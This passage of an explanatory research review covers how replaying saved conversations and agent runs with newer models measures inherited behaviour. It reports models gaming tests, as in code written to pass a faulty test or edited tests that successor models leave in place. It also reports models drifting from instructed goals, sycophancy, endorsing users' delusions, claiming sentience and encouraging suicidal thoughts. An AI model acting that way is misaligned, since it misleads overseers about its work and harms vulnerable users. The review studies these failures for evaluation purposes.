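That alone could produce the difference. Suppose the fund receives the same amount at every step, prices stay flat, and GPT-4o mini buys only green stocks. If a new model then invests all new money correctly but sells nothing, the shorter version will end with the money from 26 of its 36 steps in green stocks, a drift of 0.72. The longer version will end with the money from 42 of its 52 steps in green stocks, a drift of 0.81. The model behaves the same way in both cases but scores worse after the longer history. The shorter version may also have had only five runs per model, since the study gives the number as both five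 and ten.

Menon and colleagues count unsold stocks as drift because the agent is instructed to put the entire budget, including earlier investments, into the best stocks. This fairly measures whether the agent did its job, but it doesn't show that the transcript changed the model's goal. Qwen3-235B also left green stocks unsold in a run it had managed from the start, explaining that it had received no orders to sell. GPT-5 mini returned fully to the profit goal after a takeover only when its instructions explicitly mentioned existing investments. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be reluctance to undo earlier trades without a clear order.

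Another experiment uses a simulated emergency room, where the agent arranges the queue. It is told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages report deaths and warn of criminal charges. "Drift" here means treating the sickest first, so not everyone would call it a failure. The score is the share of insured-uninsured pairs in which the uninsured patient comes first. Three insured and two uninsured patients make six such pairs, so moving one uninsured patient to the front puts three in the wrong order, a drift of 0.5.

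The newer models recovered much better here, in experiments with five seeds each. When they took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift. In the version with a change of goal, where the first phase lasted 30 steps, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered better because the task was simpler. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so a bad ordering soon disappears, whereas a stock stays in the fund until someone sells it.

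### Separating the text from what it left behind

A resumed agent inherits the state of its environment, such as a portfolio or a set of edited files, as well as the text. The original trading study had a way to score them separately:

drift through action = share of available money put into the right stocks in a baseline run − the same share in the test run

drift through inaction = share of the final portfolio in the wrong stocks in the test run − the same share in the baseline run.

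Negative values count as 0. A model that buys well and sells nothing does well on the first score and badly on the second. Arike and colleagues used both scores for goal switching in 2025. Reporting them for the takeovers would show how much of the inherited drift came only from failing to sell stock.

Even with better scores, the cause is still unclear, because a portfolio full of green stocks might itself influence what the model buys next. A researcher can test this by varying the transcript and the portfolio independently. These invented results show the average drift ten steps after a takeover.

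| Inherited transcript | Profitable portfolio | Green portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Without drift | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| With drift | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Changing the portfolio raises drift by 0.43 or 0.45, and changing the transcript raises it by 0.13 or 0.15, so the portfolio would account for most of the effect. A transcript full of green purchases doesn't fit a portfolio of oil companies, so the researcher could add the same note to all four versions, saying that the fund has since been reorganised and listing what it now owns.

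In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran part of this design on 500 software-repair tasks, with one model starting each repair and another finishing it. The second model always worked from the files the first had edited, and it received the full transcript, a summary or no record of the earlier work. The model pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed the tests when the stronger model of each pair took over.

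| Condition | Claude pair | GPT pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |
| Takeover with files and the first model's summary | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Takeover with files and full transcript | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Weaker model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7's solve rate was 10.0 points lower with the full transcript than when it worked alone. Removing the transcript recovered 3.2 of those points, and the inherited files could explain the other 6.8. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 16.2 points, and removing the transcript recovered 12.2 of them. The weaker model's text was therefore a larger problem than the inherited files for GPT-5.6 Sol, but probably a smaller one for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure comes from a single attempt per task at each of seven switch points, so small differences could be due to chance.

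When the weaker model took over from the stronger one, removing the transcript lowered the results from 65.6% to 60.9% for the Claude pair and from 81.0% to 75.4% for the GPT pair. An inherited transcript can evidently help as well as hurt. *Handoff Debt* (2026) uses a similar design, varying only what the new model sees of the earlier work, to measure how much effort the new model spends rediscovering what the previous one had found.

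The newest models also sometimes leave inherited problems in place. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) had models take over tasks in which a weaker model had cheated, endorsed misconduct or written a false record. Five leading models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon) passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% of the same tasks when they started them themselves. They failed 56 of 165 coding takeovers, and in 44 of those failures the cheat was still in the final code.

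In one of these tasks, Kimi K3 had added a line that returned a wrong answer so the code would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo but kept the line, while GPT-6 Astra deleted it. In a similar task where the first model had edited the test itself, Claude Opus 5.5 restored the original and GPT-6 Astra left the edited version.

If the new model leaves a cheat in place, that doesn't prove it would have cheated the same way itself. It may not have noticed the cheat, or it may have hesitated to change someone else's work. In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model what its predecessor had changed. Edited tests then survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, so the models had probably overlooked them before. Code written to pass a faulty test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22, which suggests that overlooking it was rarely the main reason it survived.

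A plain conversation leaves no files or portfolio, but many chatbots now save notes about their users. If the chatbot in the prime-number example had stored the man's "discovery" as a fact, a new model would receive that note along with the transcript. Researchers should record such notes at each branch point and test the new model with and without them.

### The cost of the handover itself

Switching models may affect the next reply even if the conversation contains no drift or cheating. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* by having one model write the last reply and another write all the earlier ones. They tested all 81 ordered pairings of nine models, including the nine in which the same model wrote every reply.

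They used 200 dialogues from each of two tests. In CoQA, the user asks ten questions about a passage that stays in view, and the score is the word overlap between the last answer and the correct one. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three exchanges, such as a required keyword or a maximum length, and the conversation succeeds only if the model has met all of them. If A writes the early replies and B the last, the effect of the handover in one dialogue is

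effect = score(A, then B) − score(B throughout).

B writes the last reply in both cases, so the difference isn't simply due to B being better or worse than A. The researchers used a paired bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. They drew 200 dialogues at random, allowing repeats and keeping each dialogue's two scores together, then averaged the effects. They did this 1,000 times to get a range for the average effect. This pairing prevents differences in difficulty between dialogues from obscuring the effect.

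| Early replies | Last reply | Test | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | −7.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano | CoQA | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek V3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 |

Handing over to a different model had a significant effect in 16 of the 72 combinations on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF, where chance alone would give about four on each benchmark. Nine of the significant effects on CoQA and 16 of those on Multi-IF were improvements, mostly because GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with other models' early replies than with their own.

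These improvements may come partly from the other model writing better early replies, and not only from the change of author. On Multi-IF, the score partly reflects how well the early replies followed the instructions. Isolating the effect of authorship would require comparing own-text and foreign-text prefixes of similar quality.

Khraishi and colleagues could also predict about 70% of the variation between combinations by adding the early author's usual influence to the last author's usual response to foreign text. The early authors' influence was fairly similar on the two tests (correlation about 0.6), but the last authors' response was not (about 0.2). These correlations are rough because they come from only nine models, but they and the difference between the trading and emergency-room results are reasons not to assume that a model which resists one kind of inherited history will resist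 another.

In branch-point continuation, replacing the model can shift a score by several points for reasons unrelated to the pattern. If the recurrence rate falls from 85% to 78% after a swap, the new model may just be reacting to an unfamiliar style.

### What recurrence under a new model can prove

If a new model takes over and the pattern returns, the content of the history may be the cause. But the new model might also have the same tendency as the old one, or might be imitating how the old one wrote.

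Ruling out a tendency that both models share requires the same two controls as in a conversation. In one, the new model does the task from the start, under the same pressure and for the same total length. In the other, it continues from a neutral history, such as one in which GPT-4o mini kept pursuing the profit goal. The replacement models should also come from different developers and behave differently from the original when they start fresh.

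Choi and colleagues used a measure that makes this requirement explicit. Let v₁ and v₂ be how often the first and second model show some habit when each works alone, and let v₁₂ be how often the second shows it after inheriting the first model's history. Then

shift = (v₁₂ − v₂) / (v₁ − v₂).

If the first model normally uses 12 words per search query and the second uses 4, but the second uses 10 after taking over, it has moved 6/8 = 0.75 of the way to the first model's habit. If both models normally use 12 words, the difference between their habits is zero. Since that difference is the divisor, the comparison can't show whether the history had any effect.

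The researcher can test for imitation by passing on the same facts in different words, such as a neutral summary. Choi and colleagues found that summaries reduced the transfer of habits in all three of their environments. In web searches, the history sometimes became so long that the software replaced it with a summary partway through, and most of the measured habits then moved back towards the new model's own. At least some of the inherited behaviour therefore seems to depend on the original wording staying in the history. A summary can drop relevant facts, though, so a human should check that it still contains whatever might justify the behaviour.

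The researcher can also check whether the earlier text has to come from another model. In another trading experiment, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions and let the same model continue for ten steps. They sent no message announcing the change. They counted a model as having switched if its average drift from the old profit goal exceeded 0.8.

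The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate". A model can therefore follow its own history against its current instructions, so such behaviour can occur without the model imitating text it didn't write. The experiment doesn't show whether a model's own text influences it more than another model's text. Testing that would also require each model to continue another model's 15 steps of profit-seeking under the same changed prompt.

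### Moving the takeover step

Menon and colleagues tested a single takeover point in the 30-step run. A researcher could look for a lock-in turn by resuming the same run after steps 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 and having every new model continue for ten steps from each point. A branch could count as showing the pattern if more than half of the new money goes into green stocks over those ten steps, and unsold stocks could be scored separately. Each branch should run once with the inherited portfolio and once with a profitable one.

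In the simulation, unlike in conversations with people, the seed controls the stocks and messages. The researcher can therefore present the same next ten steps after every takeover point, except for messages that respond to the agent's choices. Without this control, a later takeover also changes the remaining task. Choi and colleagues had this problem when they moved the swap from 25% of the way through the sessions to 50% and 75%. A weaker model's history hurt a stronger model at all three points, and most at 75%, but the set of sessions that remained at 75% was different.

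Ganz and colleagues came closer to a full search, testing seven switch points up to the median length of a run. But their main results average over all seven, and they measured the success and cost of repairs, not whether a particular habit returned. They also had to leave out tasks that finished before the switch, and easier tasks tend to finish sooner. Conversations pose the same problem, since those that reach exchange 20 and those that end at exchange 5 may differ from the start. Comparisons between branch points should therefore use the same saved dialogues at each point.

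Under the definition of lock-in, GPT-4o mini can't be among the models tested on the run it began, because it drifts from a fresh start. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the profit goal after step 30, so if either is included, the run has no lock-in turn up to that point. If only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning are tested, the run might have one. That would be useful to users of those models, but it would not mean that the drift had become inescapable.

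Ten runs per model would be too few to establish even that. If the pattern appeared in all ten, the lower end of the 95% interval would be only 0.72, below the threshold of 0.8 used earlier. Reaching the threshold would take at least 16 runs, even if all of them showed the pattern. With 40 runs for each combination of the seven newer models, six takeover points and two portfolios, the search would take 3,360 ten-step runs. All of them would continue from the same saved history, which may not be typical.

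## Replaying real users' transcripts with other models

That search used a simulated fund's trading record as its history. Real people's conversations are harder to obtain and resume, but they contain the patterns that branch-point continuation is meant to explain. Researchers have begun to give these conversations to newer models to continue, mostly one reply at a time.

### One new reply to each saved message

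*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's encouragement reinforce each other. The researchers cut the transcripts into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages and looked for 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour, called codes, such as endorsing a delusion, expressing romantic interest or discouraging self-harm. They selected 677 histories, each for one code. Only 589 of these are distinct, because some windows were selected for several codes.

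The tested model receives a window up to its first user message and writes a reply. A judge model, GPT-5.1, scores from 0 to 10 how strongly the reply shows the code, and a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. The researchers then set the reply aside. For the next test, the model receives the original window up to the second user message, including what the original chatbot said in between. A window with ten user messages therefore produces ten separate replies, and the tested model never sees any of its own. The result for each code is

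rate = replies that show the behaviour / user messages answered, across all windows for that code.

These windows are extreme even for these 18 people. For each code, the researchers began with the 10% of windows where the behaviour was most frequent, and used windows where it was less frequent only when they needed more. They preferred windows that made sense without the earlier conversation, then read the candidates themselves to confirm the behaviour was there.

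### Rates by model

The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, for four of the behaviours. A high figure is bad in the first three columns and good in the last. Most of these models now have successors.

| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Romantic interest | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.4 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
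| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 40.8 | 47.7 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.2 | 9.7 | 14.3 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 13.9 | 21.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9 | 24.2 | 10.7 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 32.6 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 27.3 | 31.1 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 50.2 | 59.2 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 5.7 |
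| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 14.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 66.2 | 71.9 | 37.4 |
| Original transcript | 85.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 28.0 |

OpenAI's models became worse between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then much better by GPT-5.4. Larger models were not reliably safer. In one window the user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things". GPT-5.4 Mini answered that it has no feelings in the human sense, while the larger GPT-5.4 agreed that the user had made it feel something. The small Qwen model had low rates of the harmful behaviours, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm, so it may have engaged less with what people told it. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason longer before answering made little difference.

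Every model had lower rates than the original transcripts for the harmful categories, but much of that drop also occurred when GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again. Across the four codes that the study groups as delusional, the rate was 86.2% in the original transcripts, 50.3% in the new GPT-4o replies and 15.6% for GPT-5.4, so rerunning GPT-4o produced about half of the apparent improvement. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected windows where the chatbot behaved badly, and some of that bad behaviour was chance. They suspect that differences between the replay and the original ChatGPT service also contributed. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the new GPT-4o replies, which gives a difference of 34.7 points (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6).

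Some rates come from very few people. The windows for romantic interest and for discouraging self-harm each come from six participants. The researchers also reused the judge's instructions and cut-offs from their earlier work, which had compared the judge's scores with human labels on the original logs. They didn't repeat that comparison for each new model's replies.

### Adding earlier messages

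In a separate experiment with GPT-5.4, the researchers added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation before each window. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This resembles starting the prefix earlier while keeping the branch point fixed.

Not every window has 350 messages before it, so the longer histories come from a smaller set of conversations, which may differ in other ways. For two measures, the researchers also plotted results for a constant set of windows. And they fitted a regression that separates the number of added messages from how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour:

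chance of the behaviour = a + b × (added messages / 100) + c × (earlier share of replies with the behaviour / 0.1).

For each extra 100 messages, the delusional codes rose by about 4 percentage points and the relationship codes by about 6, while discouraging harm fell by about 4. The effects on flattery and on helping with harm were indistinguishable from zero. Moore and colleagues conclude that context has an effect beyond the repetition of one behaviour. That seems right, but the added messages came from the same troubled conversations and may contain other encouragement that the regression doesn't account for. Without a comparison using neutral text of the same length, the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of content.

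The study doesn't report rates by position within the window, although its data would make this possible. At the first user message, the tested model's input is that message alone, and at the tenth it is usually 19 messages. Plotting the rates across those ten positions would show how quickly an inherited history starts to affect them, averaged over many conversations.

### Why ten single replies are not ten continuations

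Sampling only one reply per exchange can make chance look like a pattern setting in. Suppose a new model replays ten exchanges of the prime-number conversation and encourages the man only in its last two replies. A model with an even chance of encouraging him at every exchange would encourage him in both of the last two a quarter of the time.

Each of the new model's replies is also discarded before the next test. If the model expresses doubt at exchange 5, the next test restores the original chatbot's praise, followed by the man's delighted answer. Later tests are therefore the same whether the new model was more cautious than the original or more encouraging. Each reply shows only what would happen immediately after a switch at that exchange.

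Single replies can still provide evidence against lock-in. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2% of its replies. If more than 1.5% of the prefixes gave it a true endorsement rate above 0.8, its average would be higher than 1.2%. So, if the judge is accurate, almost none of the prefixes locked GPT-5.4 into endorsing the delusion in its next reply. The evidence is much weaker for romantic interest, where an average of 21.1% is consistent with a rate above 0.8 after up to 26% of the prefixes.

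### Anthropic's tests on shared chats

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run a similar test on conversations that users shared through the feedback button on its website. *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (December 2025) describes giving newer models conversations in which people had expressed struggles with their mental health, suicide or self-harm. Older Claude models had written the original replies, some of which were poor. The table compares the share of appropriate responses with results from two other tests on self-harm. The tests were all run without the instructions that the public website adds.

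| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn test scenarios | Resumed real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models look almost the same on single messages and differ noticeably only in the longer conversations. Because the three tests used different cases, we can't tell from comparing the columns how much the inherited history itself contributed.

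Results on flattery and delusion were much worse. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of the resumed conversations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet in simulated conversations that another Claude model conducted from the start, all three scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 for flattery and for encouraging delusions. A model can evidently do well in conversations it has been in from the start and still seldom correct course in one it takes over partway through. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushback, sometimes more than users liked. The resumed conversations were a broad set that the company hadn't filtered for bad replies, so some may have contained little to correct, which would make the low rates less worrying.

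Anthropic repeated the self-harm test for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the technical report published with the model. The new model scored best, though its lead over Opus 4.5 was within the margin of error. The mental-health section of the later card for Claude Opus 4.8 includes single-message and multi-turn results but no resumed conversations.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applies the method to advice on topics such as relationships and careers. The company picked shared conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, meaning they told people what they wanted to hear, and gave part of each to Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Both were less sycophantic than earlier models, and Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate on relationship advice was half that of Opus 4.6.

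Choosing cases by an older model's failures favours the newer one, even if both write fresh replies. Suppose two models each always give in to the user on half of all topics, and the two halves are unrelated. In conversations chosen because the old model gave in, it will give in again every time, while the new model will do so half the time. The new model then looks half as sycophantic, although the two are equally so. Real models share more weaknesses than this, and the size of the bias depends on how many of the cases came from Opus 4.6. The bias also affects the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.4, since GPT-4o wrote most of the windows that Moore and colleagues selected.

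In all of these tests the developer chose the cases and graded its own models. For the guidance study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the automated grading, and staff checked a small subset by hand. Outsiders can't rerun the tests, because the conversations are private. The low figures for delusion do suggest that Anthropic was willing to publish unflattering results.

An inherited history can help, as in one example from the guidance study. A user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Given the same conversation, Opus 4.7 replied that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

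### One history, opposite effects

Whether a history helps or harms seems to depend a good deal on the model. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, tested this with a conversation between GPT-5.0 Instant, in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, and a researcher playing "Lee", an invented man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The log has 116 turns, which apparently means 116 messages, or about 58 exchanges. By the end, the chatbot has a name, claims to be conscious and keeps a shared record of evidence for the simulation.

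In December 2025, the researchers sent test messages to five models, preceded by no history, the first 50 turns or all 116. Twelve messages were the same at all three history lengths, including one in which Lee considers stopping his psychiatric medication. For these messages, any difference in replies between history lengths must come from the history or from chance. Human raters who didn't know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four safe ones, such as referring Lee to outside help.

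GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116, and its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.15. Gemini 3 Pro's risk score rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest risk overall and scored 1.65 even with no history. Its increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052).

The other two models became safer. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 1.96 to 2.79. With no history, GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor. After 50 turns, it refused to help him test the simulation and told him that his interpretations were becoming fixed. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped the shared story, admitted helping to build it and urged Lee to contact someone.

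Claude Opus 4.5's average slipped back to 2.47 with the full history, but this may not be a real decline, because the published averages can only be reproduced if the full-history figures include three additional messages, one of them a veiled reference to suicide. The significance tests used only the twelve shared messages. Still, a few of the model's replies did weaken. In one, it told Lee that his awakening was real while trying to stop him from recruiting followers.

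This log therefore has no lock-in turn within its 116 turns if the tested models include either of the safer ones. The experiment can't show when the riskier models stopped resisting, because it has only two branch points after the start. It also can't separate the effects of conversation length and content, as Nicholls and colleagues acknowledge, because the later turns are more extreme.

They collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message. As a check, they generated five more replies in each of two cases. Claude Opus 4.5 took the same position every time, and Grok 4.1 Fast endorsed Lee's suicidal thoughts in four of five. This suggests that one reply was fairly representative in those two cases, but both involved models with strong tendencies, so the check is weaker evidence about replies that could have gone either way. Newer models have since succeeded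 all five, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026.

### What a saved log leaves out

Saved logs usually omit the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions. In multi-turn tests about self-harm, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 responded appropriately 58% of the time without a system prompt and 78% of the time with the one used on its website. The margins of error are wide, at 14 and 12 points, but the company had updated that prompt to correct problems it had found. A replay without the prompt would make the current product look worse than it is. The original service's prompt may have encouraged warmth, in which case a replay without it would make the original model look more cautious than it was.

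A log may also lack the notes that the chatbot stored about the user. One user in Moore and colleagues' earlier study of the logs had a chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted it into new conversations. The message is in the log because the user entered it. If the software had stored the same text as a memory, the replay would probably omit it, and the model would start without the persona. Missing memories tend to make a replay understate how often the pattern returns. They can also make a fresh conversation look more neutral than any the user could have started.

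Some models write hidden reasoning before each reply, and saved chats seldom include it. In Nicholls and colleagues' study, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user appeared to be role-playing. If a chatbot made such a note and then answered in character, a new model would see only the answer and may take it as sincere. This could bias the new model toward joining in more readily or objecting more strongly. However, if the original software discarded the reasoning after each reply, the later replies never depended on it, so its absence doesn't bias the replay.

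Sampling settings affect the rates more predictably. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest words. At temperature T, each probability p becomes

p^(1/T) / (the sum of the same quantity over all possible next words).

A replay at a lower temperature than the original would push rates towards 0 or 1. If one word decides whether a reply is warm or cool, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, the probability of a warm reply rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5. This would lift the rate over a threshold of 0.8 even though the model and the history are the same.

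The original model version may no longer be available, and versions that share a name can behave differently. Anthropic first reported 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the resumed self-harm conversations, then corrected this to 91% because the lower figure came from an earlier version. Moore and colleagues reran a GPT-4o version from November 2024, and Nicholls and colleagues used one from May 2024. Both predate OpenAI's more sycophantic update of 2025. In DelusionEval's windows, 26% of the chatbot messages have no recorded model. If a researcher measures the fresh-conversation rate with a milder version than the user had, the rate will be too low, and the researcher will attribute part of the old version's tendency to the conversation history.

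### When the user's next message stops fitting

Moore and colleagues discard each new reply because the user's next saved message responds to what the original chatbot said. In the prime-number example, the chatbot calls the pattern striking in exchange 7, and the man might open exchange 8 with "I knew you'd see it too! Who should I tell first?" That message makes no sense if a new model has just said that the pattern is well known. The model might take it as a sign of confusion or go along with it as if the two had agreed, and either way it would be responding to a conversation that no person would have had.

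The user's saved messages usually stop fitting the conversation at the first changed reply, and the mismatch grows because each later message depends on more exchanges that never happened in the replay. A few messages still fit, such as a question on a new subject. A researcher could ask readers to identify the messages that fit, but these would mostly be the ones that depend least on the chatbot's replies, so they are the least useful for studying how the user and the chatbot influence each other.

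Stopping after one reply avoids the problem, but it misses the user's objection and any encouragement that would come later. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of the others. People may push back more in difficult conversations, so pushback may not be the whole cause. But a model that corrects course once might well give in during the next exchange, and a replay that ends after the correction would still count as a success. Continuing past the first reply requires new user messages, which a simulated user usually writes.

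The original chatbot's earlier replies partly shaped even the man's last message before the new reply, so swapping the model alone can't separate the effect of those replies from the effect of the excitement they produced in him.

### Consent and privacy

People wrote these conversations in private, often in distress. For the logs behind DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues recruited users through a survey approved by their university's ethics board. The Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, also provided logs after obtaining consent and removing identifying details. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and could not have agreed to let other models continue the conversation. The relatives, colleagues and strangers who appear in such logs haven't agreed either.

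A participant swap also requires researchers to send the conversation to the company that operates the new model, unless they run the model on their own computers. Testing models from five developers can mean sharing a user's account of a crisis with five companies. Consent to academic analysis doesn't obviously cover this, so researchers should ask for separate consent.

Removing names helps protect users' privacy, but it changes the text. Moore and colleagues used software to replace identifying details with invented ones, and eight team members then checked the windows by hand. In one published example, a user is packing for an "Angela Crane cruise", presumably because the software mistook the cruise line's name for a personal detail. The researchers warn that a model might detect from such odd replacements that it is being tested, which could make it more careful than it would be with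 a real user.

Careful checking also limited the windows to 20 messages. The team judged that it could not reliably anonymise the longer histories, so it doesn't release them, although they are the ones most needed to find a lock-in turn. The paper is inconsistent about whether even the short windows are available. One passage says that the team is releasing only its code, while others say that the data are available under a use agreement.

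At Anthropic, users consent by pressing the feedback button, which shares the conversation with the company. This gives Anthropic far more material than a university team can collect, but only from people who chose to rate a reply. Nicholls and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing Lee. They could publish the full transcript, with every test message and reply, so anyone can resume the conversation from any turn.

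## Path dependence: what the history itself carries

Lee's conversation, like any saved log, is a single history. Suppose a chatbot accepts his simulation theory in 90% of continuations from some exchange onward. Almost any conversation of that length with a man like Lee might reach the same point, or this one might have taken a course that most others would have avoided. We can't find out which is true by sampling more continuations of the same log. Economists and biologists have the same problem with markets and species, and some of their definitions and experiments can be used for conversations.

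### Three urns

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models customers choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A few chance events can give one technology a lead, which makes it more attractive to the next customer. The economy may become locked into that technology even if it is not the better one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies will not easily reverse the outcome. In an earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur wrote that small events "are not always averaged away".

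The model can be treated as a random walk in which one technology's lead grows or shrinks with each customer. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that this walk has absorbing barriers, so a lead that reaches one is permanent. If technologies instead become less attractive as they spread, the barriers reflect the walk back and neither technology becomes locked in.

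Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term has become a fashionable way to say that history matters. He uses urns of coloured balls to separate its meanings. Three urns are enough here, each starting with one maroon and one brown ball:

- In the first, someone draws a ball and puts it back. The chance of maroon is always one half, whatever came before. A chatbot with a fixed tendency is like this.
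- In the second, the Pólya urn, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If m of the first n draws were maroon, the chance that the next one is maroon is (m + 1)/(n + 2). Every such urn settles at some share of maroon balls, but the share can be anything from 0 to 1.
- In the third, the ball goes back with another of the opposite colour. A run of maroon makes brown more likely, and the share always returns to one half.

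In the third urn, the past affects the next draw but not the long-run share. Page calls an effect on the next draw outcome dependence and an effect on the long-run share equilibrium dependence. The Pólya urn has both. A chatbot that is warmer for two exchanges after a compliment and then returns to normal shows only outcome dependence. The end states that Ko and Geiping found also look like equilibria that don't depend on history, since models reached them on many topics.

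Page argues that the Pólya urn, the standard example of path dependence, is not strictly path-dependent, because the order of the draws doesn't matter. If the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, drawing maroon, maroon, brown has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and drawing brown, maroon, maroon has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. Both leave three maroon balls and two brown ones, so the odds for later draws are the same too. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for cases where order matters. A conversation is path-dependent in this sense if a warning followed by six flattering replies has a different effect from six flattering replies followed by a warning.

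Early draws still matter more than later ones in the Pólya urn. The first draw changes the chance of drawing maroon next from one half to either one third or two thirds, while the hundredth changes it by less than one percentage point.

### What counts as the present situation

For a chatbot without outside memory, the whole prefix is the present state, so in that sense its next reply always depends only on the present. The question is whether a summary of the prefix, such as the latest exchange or the number of flattering replies so far, would predict the rest of the conversation as well as the whole prefix does.

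To test whether the latest exchange alone predicts recurrence, a researcher could take two conversations about prime numbers, one with six flattering replies and one with none, and end both with the same exchange. If the recurrence rates still differ, the earlier text matters. To test whether the number of flattering replies is enough, the researcher could shuffle the exchanges within one conversation. If the rate changes, order matters as well, although shuffling can also make the conversation incoherent, which could itself change the rate.

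### Rerunning the conversation from the start

These tests show whether the model responds to differences between histories, but not how much the histories would differ if the same conversation happened again. To measure that, the researcher can rerun the entire conversation ten times between the original chatbot and a simulated version of the man, with the same instructions and opening message. The researcher then cuts off each rerun after exchange 6 and continues it many times, and the judge checks whether the chatbot claims a discovery in exchange 10 of each continuation.

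Let r be the rate for one rerun and p the average of these rates. The variance of the yes-or-no outcome splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[r(1 − r)] + Var(r).

E means the average over reruns. The first part is the uncertainty that remains within a typical history after exchange 6, and the second is the difference between histories.

| Rates after exchange 6 in ten reruns | Average | Within histories | Between histories |
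|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Five at 0.1 and five at 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |

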